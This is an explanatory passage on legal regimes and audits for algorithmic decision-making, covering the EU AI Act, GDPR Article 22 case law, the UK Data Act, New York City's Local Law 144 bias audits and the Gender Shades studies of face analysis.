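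The Act is also vague about the standard an auditor should apply. It requires providers to take "appropriate measures" against possible biases and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no numerical threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. National authorities can then demand proof, so a regulator has much better access than a university researcher or a journalist.

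Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects them similarly seriously, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rejected nurse could learn how much her ranking mattered, but not how the software treated the other 999 applicants.

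### Sensitive data and the new dates

An auditor needs to know who belongs to each group to compare them, but European law restricts the use of personal data such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The hospital can now use such data to check for bias itself, but the extension doesn't require it to.

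An organisation may use sensitive data to check for bias only if the check is impossible with other data, including anonymous or synthetic data. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first. It must also prevent other parties from getting access, which, read literally, could keep the data from an outside auditor. The hospital might then have to run the auditor's calculations on its own computers and hand over only the totals, which the auditor would find harder to verify.

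According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

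### Decisions that software makes alone

Until those deadlines, Europeans rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

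The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule easily, by having a person press the final button. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

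The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the bank would be unable to give one and the agency would not have to. Under the judgment, the score's legal status therefore depends on whether the bank's staff have actual or only formal control over the decision.

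In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court considered how much such a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had actually used her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

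If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. One independent body can therefore examine material that the customer may never see.

This kind of explanation can help the customer correct an error or improve her chances. It is less useful to an auditor, who needs to compare many people. A firm could truthfully tell each woman it rejects that a higher income would have changed her result, without revealing that it demands a higher income from women than from men. Researchers could collect and compare hundreds of these answers, but they would first have to find people willing to request them.

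Britain has moved in the other direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they inform people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what this means. The British approach relies more on people objecting afterwards, which many Australians with false benefit debts could not do.

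### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) goes further than European law in one respect, by making employers commission outside audits and publish the results. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. When it took effect in July 2023, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

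Each year, an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software selects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a difference among the top scores, as in the hospital example. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the software, but it does not have to offer them a human alternative unless another law requires one.

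Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. An employer that insists its recruiters give equal weight to an interview is not covered, even if the software determines who gets the interview.

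For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt or put the report where a student could not find it. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers who clearly comply, but they cannot tell how many of the rest were required to.

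Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may see less risk in ignoring the law than in publishing evidence for a lawsuit. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which may mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse figures did not publish them.

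Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a report, although nearly all of them use software to manage applications. Most reports did not show a breach of the four-fifths rule, but many of the tools could have breached it once the researchers allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could follow the results over time without a saved copy.

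The city did little to correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

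The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Demonstrations would be an improvement because officials could check an employer's account of how it uses a tool. The law would still have a narrow scope and no pass mark.

### Paperwork or real change?

Critics of mandatory audits fear "audit washing", in which a company uses a narrow or friendly audit to make a harmful system look safe. New York's experience supports this fear, because an employer could comply with the law using a table of ratios based on incomplete data, and applicants could easily mistake that table for proof that the software was fair.

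The law may still have changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided such tools even without enforcement. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the employers presumably went back to human recruiters, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their recruiters' bias.

The best evidence that audits can improve a system comes from face analysis, where researchers acted without a legal mandate. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers published the results and named the companies, which were IBM, Microsoft and Face++.

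In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. The three companies in the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies differed in other ways, and the first three might have improved their products anyway, but the contrast makes it likely that the audit helped.

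These auditors could work without access to the companies' models or training data because anyone could submit a photograph, and they had assembled their own set of faces whose correct labels they knew. An outsider cannot do the same with software that ranks job applicants, because only the employer sees the scores and nobody has a list of the applicants who would have done the job best. The researchers who exposed the racial bias in the care-management software also needed inside access.

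Companies can also audit their own systems. AI100 notes that in 2018 Amazon had to discard a recruiting tool because it had learned a bias against women from past hiring data. A company that looks for such problems can fix them sooner than any outsider could, but if it finds one and does nothing, the public may never know.

Some of the faults in New York's law would be easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend storing audits in a central archive, standardising their format and preserving old reports. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses hiring software, even if it believes its tool is exempt. Researchers could then distinguish employers that don't use hiring software from those that use it without an audit.

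The threat of lawsuits is harder to address. If lawmakers protected employers from liability for what they reveal in an audit, more employers would probably publish bad results. But applicants who had suffered discrimination might lose the evidence they needed to get compensation. A compromise would be to protect an employer only if it corrected the problem within a few months and paid for a second audit to confirm the correction.
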